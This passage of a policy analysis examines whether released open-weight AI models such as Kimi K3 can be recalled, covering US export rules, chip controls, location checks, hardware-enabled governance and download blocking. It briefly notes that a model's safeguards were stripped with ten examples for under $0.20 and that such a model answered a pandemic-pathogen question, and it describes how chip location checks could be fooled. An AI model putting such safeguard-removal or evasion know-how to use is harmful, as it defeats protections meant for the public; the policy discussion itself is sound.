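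The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI laboratories. Companies would not have to follow it, but large ones often follow such advice because ignoring it would look bad after a breach. In the spring, the State Department began a diplomatic campaign to tell other governments about alleged copying of American models.

The same accusation led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Sanctions might punish Moonshot and deter others, but K3 would run as before. Sanctions could also run into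 a legal limit, because the main US sanctions law doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials". That term arguably covers Fable 5, according to the Harvard essay. It would seem to cover freely published weights at least as well.

### Naming the companies that use Chinese models

The latest idea, which Reuters reported in November, would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. They said it was meant to discourage use without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

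It would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen to power a customer service agent. Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States, which kept the data separate and protected.

Disclosure has an advantage over measures aimed at hosts, because it could also apply to a company running a downloaded copy on its own servers. But officials would have to rely on that company to tell them, and people using a model at home would be unaffected. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The coding tool Cursor has a model called Composer 2, built on a version of the Chinese model Kimi, and its users could easily think of it as American. A disclosure rule would miss many such cases unless it covered derivatives, and a company that had bought a derivative might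 not know where it came from.

Airbnb's answer also raises the question of what disclosure is for. Running the weights in the United States mostly prevents data from flowing to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and welcomed the idea, said risks remain even then. Some officials and politicians also fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese AI, and a public list would at least show how many use it. In October, Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its customers may care more about price than most, so the ranking is weak evidence about American business in general.

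Reuters found that, as of 18 November, the government had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. It wasn't clear whether the disclosure plan was gaining support, and there was no sign of a restriction by early December. Moolenaar and another committee chair were investigating companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, but an investigation does not require companies to stop using those models.

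### The industry's case against broad restrictions

The reports of possible restrictions set off a campaign by technology companies. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, more than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

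The signatories admitted that developers lose control of released weights, but argued that a ban was the wrong response. They said that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable strength. They also pointed out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

The June order supports that last argument better than anything in the letter. Fable 5's users lost access because of a dispute they had no part in, while a company running an open model on its own servers would have kept working. HSF Kramer advised businesses to make contingency plans for this kind of loss. A foreign company might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model it can keep to a stronger one that officials in Washington can take away. But because companies can keep the weaker model, it can't be withdrawn if it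 turns out to be dangerous.

Many signatories had a financial interest in the outcome. DoorDash sends some internal tasks through Kimi, and SpaceX owns the company that makes Cursor. The letter doesn't mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* observed, although the models officials were discussing were Chinese. The companies on the other side had interests too. In July, Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic in June, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

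Anthropic didn't sign the letter. When critics accused the company of wanting a ban, Amodei denied it and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also favoured mandatory testing for both Chinese and other models. The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that the campaign had gone too far if it meant that open models should be exempt from the duty to reduce risks.

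Testing seems the more promising compromise, but it gives a regulator less control over a foreign model. An American regulator could tell an American developer to wait for the results before publishing. Government testers also tested K3, but Moonshot didn't have to wait for their results. A bad result could at most lead the regulator to stop American hosts from offering the model or to warn its users.

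Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against a ban on models on economic grounds, comparing it to the high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Those tariffs raised prices, and Brookings expects a ban to provoke retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. But a downloaded model is harder to block than a car, because the government can stop a car at the port, while people can keep copying a model inside the country after importing it becomes illegal.

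By 24 July the White House had moved closer to the industry's position. Notebookcheck reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, now explicitly defended open models, while the administration kept up its accusations against China. Officials could take both positions because punishing a company for alleged theft doesn't require restricting open weights in general.

### Where export controls can still act

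Two Lawfare articles later that year addressed the questions this left open. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

Export controls can do little about the download itself when the weights come from China, but they can restrict what a Chinese developer needs to build the model. That includes chips, and it may include access to American models if distillation contributes as much to Chinese progress as officials claim. The legal theory behind the June order, that using a hosted model counts as an export, could therefore help against Moonshot. Under that theory, Commerce could require a licence before a Chinese laboratory sends questions to an American model. If courts reject it, Commerce would need Congress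 to pass the remote-access bill first.

The US government's last good opportunity to control an American open-weight model comes just before publication. The Commerce Department could in principle tell a developer that it needs a licence to put the files online, since foreigners will download them. A 2025 export rule briefly put some model weights on the control list before the administration dropped the rule. After publication, Commerce may lose its legal power to restrict the files because of the exemption for widely available software, and copying makes them impractical to control at about the same time.

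An earlier Lawfare article called it a fallacy to believe that denying technology to rivals keeps America ahead. K3's high rankings are consistent with that view but don't prove it, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without the existing controls.

### What a ban would require

In November, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma asked in *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's or organisation's control over the technology it depends on).

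A ban would first need a definition that covers derivatives, or companies could fine-tune a forbidden model and rename it, much as OctoAI had renamed WizardLM-2. The definition also couldn't be too broad, because many American products contain something derived from a Chinese model, and a rule that covered all of them would punish businesses for their suppliers' choices.

Lawmakers would then have to decide what to do about existing copies. A ban on importing weights, like the one in Senator Hawley's bill, might leave those copies legal, while a ban on using them would immediately put every company with K3 on its servers in violation. Neither ban would do much about private copies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concluded that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

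The government would also have to keep people from downloading new copies from abroad. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, explains that a country banning open weights while others allow them would have to restrict certain websites. To do that, the government would need the country's network operators to block foreign hosts and any new mirrors.

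## Controls on chips and networks

Anyone who wants to use a copied model needs chips to run it and usually a network to download it. In January 2025 the US government issued an export rule that covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of some AI models. The rule exempted published weights, and the government dropped it before companies had to comply. Chip controls have tightened again since then, but they slow the training of new models much more than they stop people from running copies they already have.

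### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the rule required a licence to export a model's weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California had used in SB 1047. The rule made exceptions for close allies, but BIS would normally have refused applications to send weights to China.

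The rule did not apply to published weights, however much computing power was used to train them. BIS judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks. Legal caution may also have played a part, since some American courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

BIS also left out closed models weaker than the best published one, because people have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one for free. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved. If someone had published a model better than every closed one, the rule would have covered no weights, however dangerous the closed models were.

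It is less clear how the rule would have treated a leak. Export law counts technology as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. A company whose weights had leaked could have argued that its restrictions still applied, even though anyone with the torrent could ignore them. BIS never had to decide the question.

In its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over closed models that companies trained abroad on controlled American chips. The rule expressly covered fine-tuned and quantised versions, so shrinking a stolen file wouldn't have put it outside the law. The law firm Gibson Dunn thought few closed models anywhere would have fallen outside this claim, but noted that BIS had arguably been extending its authority abroad much faster than its ability to enforce it.

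On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove most of the rule, including the category for model weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category was still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, though the department relied on other powers.

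### Chip controls in late 2026

Chips are easier to control than weights because they can't be copied like computer files. But US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case.

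The rule of November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about

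12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If those 760 chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a fairly typical figure for training, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a company that respected the limit would struggle to train a leading model. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on.

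BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule controls the supply and use of the chips, so BIS did not have to rely on the disputed theory behind its June order, that using a hosted model is itself an export. Morrison Foerster still considers some of the rule's claims about existing data centres open to challenge.

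Smuggling weakens the controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, about seven times the limit in the November rule.

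### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would catch smuggled chips by making them report their location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a system based on pings. In such a system, a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and nothing is faster, so

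greatest possible distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. A smuggler can't make a distant chip reply faster than light allows, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have a computer in Singapore answer in its place.

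CSET concluded that location checks were affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also found significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention. It wanted officials to follow up leads with physical inspections, and it recommended that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

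The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The chip industry's trade association had called the required tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

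Nvidia has since started a narrower scheme of its own. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company would require "neoclouds" (businesses that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them. This makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, though smugglers won't cooperate.

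None of these checks shows what a chip is running, so a chip in an approved data centre could run a leaked model and still pass all of them.

### The hardware needed to run a copy

Memory is the main hardware limit on the use of existing copies. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, so the minimum memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. The table assumes 4 bits per weight.

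| Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A good laptop |
| 65 billion | 32.5 GB | One 48 GB workstation card or two 24 GB gaming cards |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB data-centre cards |

Real files are somewhat larger, and the software needs some working memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a leading open model when it came out in January 2026, has about one trillion parameters, and its files take up about 600 GB even with most weights stored at 4 bits. A standard server with eight 80 GB cards can hold it, but the server costs a few hundred thousand dollars new.

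K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster but saves little memory, since the next token may need different parameters. Someone willing to wait for slow answers can keep most of the weights in cheaper memory or on a disk.

Few people can run the largest open models well at home. Most others have to rent chips from a company, and a government could order these companies to refuse anyone running a forbidden model. But the companies would need to know what their customers run, and many customers would prefer that they not check. The November rule doesn't require companies to refuse these customers. Its limit is 760 H100s, which can hold about 95 copies of a model as large as K2.5.

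The barrier also doesn't keep a given level of ability out of reach for long. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming card could run open models about as good as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is more than a year old, and it rests on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of small models. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

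The abilities of large models reach home computers quickly, mainly because developers keep training smaller models that match the old large ones. A particular trillion-parameter model might stay too big for most home computers for many years, even if smaller models with the same abilities can run on them in about a year. Controls on chips could still give defenders some time to prepare, and a year would help if they used it.

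### Chips that verify what they run

Some researchers want chips that can check the computations they run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one such design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The manufacturer would seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. The design was still a concept in mid-2025.

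With suitable chips, a developer could also encrypt its weights so that only approved hardware could unlock them, and a thief who copied the files could not use them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its unsolved problems how to ensure that weights run only on approved chips, under a licence that the chip verifies. Even a perfect solution would not protect LLaMA or Kimi K3, because people already have those weights unencrypted.

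Chips could stop readable copies only by refusing to run them. They could check for a list of forbidden models, but these would be hard to recognise because running a language model is mostly a long series of multiplications, and fine-tuning or quantisation changes the numbers. A restriction to approved programs would be much harder to evade, but everyone who wrote software for the chips would need approval, including the great majority who had never used a leaked model.

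Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for governing hardware instead of restricting access to open weights. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of these chips. For most other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending their data abroad. Gomes argues that cutting off access would make these countries more dependent on foreign providers and push other users toward unmonitored channels. Rules built into the chips would let weights circulate while giving authorities some oversight.

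Gomes proposes starting with three rules: logs of large training runs, a link between each leading model and approved machines, and regular check-ins by the chips. The table compares these rules with location checks and with chips that run only approved programs.

| Measure | What the authority would monitor | Whom it would monitor | What remains unbuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Where each chip is | Data-centre operators and other chip owners | An independent network of servers |
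| Training logs | Computing used in large training runs | Developers above a threshold | Proof that works across very large clusters |
| Approved machines for leading models | Each running copy | Anyone running such a model | Protection for the largest models on graphics processors |
| Regular check-ins | Whether a chip still follows the rules | Every owner of a governed chip | The governed chips and an authority trusted to license them |
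| Approved programs only | Everything the chip runs | Every user | Nearly all of it |

The training logs would miss the removal of a model's safeguards, one of the changes people worry about most. Gomes points out that researchers did this with ten examples for less than $0.20, which involves far too little computing to appear in a log of large training runs. The requirement for approved machines would do more to limit copying, but a model that runs only on approved machines is hardly open in the sense that Gomes wants to defend. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Gomes's claim that the starting rules would not restrict how people deploy models.

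Gomes cites chip smuggling as evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere, but people who smuggle chips to avoid export controls would presumably also smuggle chips without a supervisor. Another example is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations prohibited. That is evidence that people ignore workplace bans, but it doesn't show what they would do if they couldn't get open weights.

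Gomes's historical comparison is stronger. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. Controls on physical goods have worked better. This supports controlling chips, but it doesn't show that a chip can detect when it is running a forbidden model.

Parts of the technology already exist. Processors can run a program in a sealed-off area and prove to an outsider which program it is. But most such systems use ordinary processors, and graphics processors ran models about 12 times faster on average in tests that Gomes cites. Another system, which Gomes offers as part of the foundation for tying models to machines, moved a protected program between computers with an interruption of 0.7 seconds. That figure applies to programs with up to 16 KB of data, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model are about 30 million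 times larger. Engineers might need to move only a secret key instead of the weights, but they would still have to protect the model while it ran.

Then there are all the chips already in use. Gomes accepts that these would remain largely outside the system for years, but expects their share to fall as new ones replace them. Suppose total computing power doubles every year and every new chip is governed. After three years, ungoverned chips would account for at most

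1 ÷ 2^3 = 0.125

or 12.5% of the total. This would be real progress toward controlling new training runs, which need huge numbers of chips. It would do much less about existing copies, because the old chips could still run every model they could run before.

For computers that are not connected to the internet, Gomes suggests giving each chip a licence that it can check offline. If the owner does not renew the licence before it expires, the chip slows down or stops. Whoever issues the licences could also use them against a commercial rival or a political opponent. To guard against this, Gomes would require several parties to sign any order to restrict a chip, independent auditors to review each action, and the rules themselves to expire on a set date. Gomes concedes that getting chip makers to adopt any of this may be harder than designing it.

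### Blocking downloads

A government could instead order internet providers to block a site that offers forbidden weights, which would stop some casual users. Web connections are normally encrypted, though, so a provider can usually see that a customer is visiting Hugging Face but not which of its millions of models they are downloading. Unless Hugging Face agreed to hide the forbidden model from visitors in that country, the provider would have to block the whole site.

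China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers get many of the same models from mirrors and a domestic site, ModelScope. The authorities seem to tolerate this, so the case doesn't show how well a block could work if a government were determined to enforce it. People can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their traffic inside an encrypted connection to a computer elsewhere.

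Torrents are harder to block because the files come from other users, whose addresses keep changing. Providers can block known trackers and slow traffic that looks like a torrent, but this also affects people sharing free software and other legal files. If users encrypt the transfer, the provider sees little more than the addresses and the amount of data.

The amount of data someone downloads is weak evidence that they are downloading leaked weights. At 100 megabits per second, 500 GB takes about 11 hours to download. That would stand out in many homes, but it could easily be an online backup. The 4 GB version of the smallest LLaMA model is about the size of a film.

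A government could recognise weights inside encrypted traffic only if it got the keys, banned encryption it couldn't read, or required software on everyone's devices that checked files before they were sent. Banks, hospitals and ordinary people use the same encryption to protect their data. Even with these measures, someone could carry the weights across a border on a small disk.

Anthropic can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold its weights because it owns those systems and can inspect everything on them. A government would need similar access to everyone's connections to slow the spread of weights that have already leaked.

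## Does the failure of recall justify control before release?

The table lists the main attempts to remove, forbid or pre-empt copies. "Uninvolved people" are those who had done nothing harmful and had no part in the dispute. In most cases nobody has counted them.

| Case | Who acted, and on whom | What happened to the copies | Uninvolved people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta, on Hugging Face and GitHub | The torrent and other copies remained | Perhaps some owners of the 403 disabled repositories |
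| Mistral's leaked model, 2024 | Mistral took no public action | All remained, even the original page | None |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft, on its own pages | Users uploaded it again | No sign of any |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway, on its own page | A replacement had 2.36 million downloads | People who relied on the old page; no count |
| SB 1047, 2024 | California's legislature, on large developers | No effect, because the governor vetoed it | None |
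| Export rule, 2025 | BIS, on exporters of chips and closed weights | No effect; it exempted published weights | Few, since officials dropped it before companies had to comply |
| Civitai's ban, 2025 | Civitai, on uploaders | It deleted at least 50,000 models; over 5,000 reappeared elsewhere | Makers of harmless models; no count |
| British generator offence, 2026 | Parliament, on makers and holders | No effect by late August, when it was not yet in force | None so far |
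| Heretic, 2026 | Meta, on the project | The project deleted its own Llama derivatives; others remained | Users of those derivatives; no count |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Commerce Department, on Anthropic | No public copies existed; all public access ended | Hundreds of millions, by Anthropic's description |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Nobody yet, though officials discussed several measures | Anyone can still download it | None |
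| Chip rule, November 2026 | BIS, on chip suppliers and data centres | No effect | Honest chip buyers in newly covered countries; no count |

Some copies survived wherever the files had become public. Only Anthropic's two models, whose weights had never left the company's control, were completely withdrawn, and that withdrawal also cut off by far the most people who had done nothing wrong. The cases differ mainly in how much the people holding the files cooperated and what they wanted the models for. Heretic's developers complied with a letter, for example, while Civitai's users organised to defeat the ban.

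The list probably makes recall look slightly more hopeless than it is. If a developer persuaded the only three people who had downloaded a leaked file to delete it, nobody else would hear about the leak. But persuasion could work only in the first minutes or hours after a leak.

### The argument in four steps

The case for acting before release goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public.
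2. Some models could do so much damage that even a few remaining copies would be too many.
3. Only control over developers, chips or networks can prevent that damage.
4. Governments can keep this control within acceptable limits.

If all four claims are true, governments should impose the control before release. People who agree about recall can still disagree about policy if some of them reject one of the other claims.

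The claim that released weights cannot be recalled is the best supported, and supporters of openness accept it too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to take back access as one of five distinctive properties of open models and cites the LLaMA leak.

The most useful reply is that a ban doesn't need to reach every copy. Mark MacCarthy writes in Tech Policy Press that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He notes that gun laws improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. A banned model would become as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else sold on the dark web. This is a good argument for bans as a way to reduce use, which Civitai's ban may have done, but it doesn't help if one copy in the wrong hands is enough to cause a disaster.

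### When a few copies are too many

The clearest example of such a technology is imaginary. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass. Threats of punishment would fail because some people would use the bomb even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this.

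Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present state of the world, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

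The paper isn't about model weights, but one of its arguments shows why reduction can disappoint. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model, and the number needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 10,000. If n of them can still get the model, then

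chance of catastrophe = log₁₀(n) ÷ 4

If all 10,000 people who would misuse the model have it, the chance is 1. It is about 0.92 if 5,000 have it and 0.5 if 100 do, so taking the model away from 99% of them only halves the risk. If the harm instead grew in proportion to the number of users, as it roughly does with abusive images, the same measure would prevent 99% of it. The starting numbers are invented, but the two kinds of harm do differ in this way.

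Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, comparing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model to a recipe for a bioweapon, which would be "irreversibly proliferated" once public. They worry more about public release than about theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to build bioweapons. They therefore propose an international agreement never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

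Kapoor and colleagues would ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what already exists. Their method requires an analyst to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. They examined seven studies of different dangers and found six incomplete by this standard. Those six couldn't by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make them wrong.

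When they applied the method themselves, they found a considerable added risk from fake intimate images, because open models could produce pictures of particular people and were easy to use. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. That judgement dates from 2024, and Anthropic's 2026 tests, in which an open-weight model wrote working browser exploits, are a good reason to repeat the analysis.

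Evidence for a catastrophic added risk is much weaker. MacCarthy describes a test in which a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. That is alarming, but an answer doesn't show that the model could help a beginner complete the laboratory work, or that it gave more help than a library would. None of the downloadable models in the table has clearly reached the level at which even a few copies would pose an unacceptable risk, so for now the argument depends on a forecast about later models.

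### Waiting for evidence

Dangerous weights may already be public by the time there is proof that they are dangerous. NTIA warned in its 2024 report that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities existed.

NTIA still chose to monitor weights and prepare to act, rather than restrict them or simply accept or promote openness. According to its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

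The plan relies on what NTIA's *Recommendations* calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials can use this time to test the closed model. For each risk, they would choose warning signs, a threshold and a set of responses in advance, and act if the signs crossed the threshold. The plan would be sensible if the runway were long enough.

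Legislators who wait until a leading closed model shows a dangerous capability will probably finish their work after open weights with that capability are public. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an essay opposing controls on weights, describes the gap between leading closed and open models as perhaps a matter of quarters rather than years. Britain's offence against abuse-image generators was still not in force 18 months after it was announced in February 2025.

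Bostrom makes the same point about surveillance systems, which he says governments can't build overnight. They could build one early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that even an idle system makes oppression more likely. A standing power to delay one company's release for a few months carries a smaller version of this risk. NTIA's plan would need that sort of power, since monitoring achieves little if officials can't act on the results in time.

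### Other ways to prevent the harm

The claim that *only* upstream control can prevent the harm looks too strong, even by the standards of people who favour prevention. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own the machines. Howard (2023), arguing from the opposite side in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reaches a similar idea. He thinks securing every desktop DNA printer would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

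Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from unexpected shocks. Examples include early-warning systems, better defences against known threats, and protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They also favour open models, which let more people build defences, but they accept that openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

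Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if society depends on a few companies keeping their weights secret, one theft can defeat the whole policy, and officials may have neglected other defences because they trusted the secrecy. This is a strong reason to prepare for leaks, but a weaker reason to make them more likely. A government can protect weights and screen DNA orders at the same time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't regard secrecy as permanent either. They write that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the delay is worth its drawbacks, and whether governments would use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note the long-standing criticism that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. They take this as a reason to spend more, but it also suggests that relying on resilience alone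 could leave people unprotected for years.

Howard would regulate what people do with models. He argues that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, and that we usually punish the person who misuses a general tool, not its maker. Punishing misuse works well for fraud and most other crimes, but it works badly for an attacker who expects to die or doesn't care about prison, and nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic afterwards.

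### Keeping the control within limits

Howard worries mainly about power. People inside an AI company can train the full model further and use it for anything, while others get only a restricted service. He thinks that if AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference would give a few companies an advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. A licensing board would make things worse, because companies would try to capture it and newcomers would need its permission to compete.

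Howard also thinks control would fail, since people would steal the weights or train their own. If the weights spread only to criminals and rich organisations, while law-abiding people go without, control could both fail and concentrate power, as he predicts. Power wouldn't stay concentrated for long if the weights spread as widely as LLaMA's, which were available to almost anyone within a week. But a government or criminal group that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it to itself, and then Howard's fear would be justified.

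Narayanan and Kapoor object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that belief in catastrophic AI risk is one of them. They say this concern motivated many scholars who opposed SB 1047. The principle is attractive but hard to apply when the people who reject a belief might also be harmed if it is true. Evidence of a specific danger would help more than any general theory in deciding whether control before release is justified.

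Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to keep their proposals fairly limited. They reject a single government project to build superintelligence, and they would rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than license them. They want security strong enough to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, but they don't ask for enough to stop superpowers, partly because that would drive out the many Chinese researchers in American companies. Their plans for chips go further. A chip could shut itself down if it crossed a border or missed a periodic authorisation, which raises the same worry about abuse as Gomes's expiring licences.

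The American record in 2026 gives the critics some support. In June the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to stop a hosted model. By July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a decision the companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. In August the administration completed a framework for testing models before release. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

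The testing is voluntary, but executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). People outside the process can't tell whether officials apply a consistent standard or favour some companies.

This power had limits too. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's export rule, and Commerce lifted its June order after 18 days, so early controls don't automatically become permanent. But politicians and negotiations seem to have produced these reversals, not courts enforcing a clear limit, which makes them less reassuring about the rule of law. A power with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would be much easier to defend than the one Commerce used.

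### Does failed recall lead governments upstream?

There is some evidence that governments act earlier because recall fails, though this doesn't settle whether they should. The senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA asked mostly about its decisions before release. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November compares Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The committee chairmen fear the same will happen with Chinese AI, which their report finds is already widely used and hard to track.

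They start from the difficulty of removal, but control over releases is not their main conclusion. The headings of their recommendations include building an American alternative, "Know What Is Running", and making illicit extraction from American models costly. Their position therefore fits only part of the causal claim.

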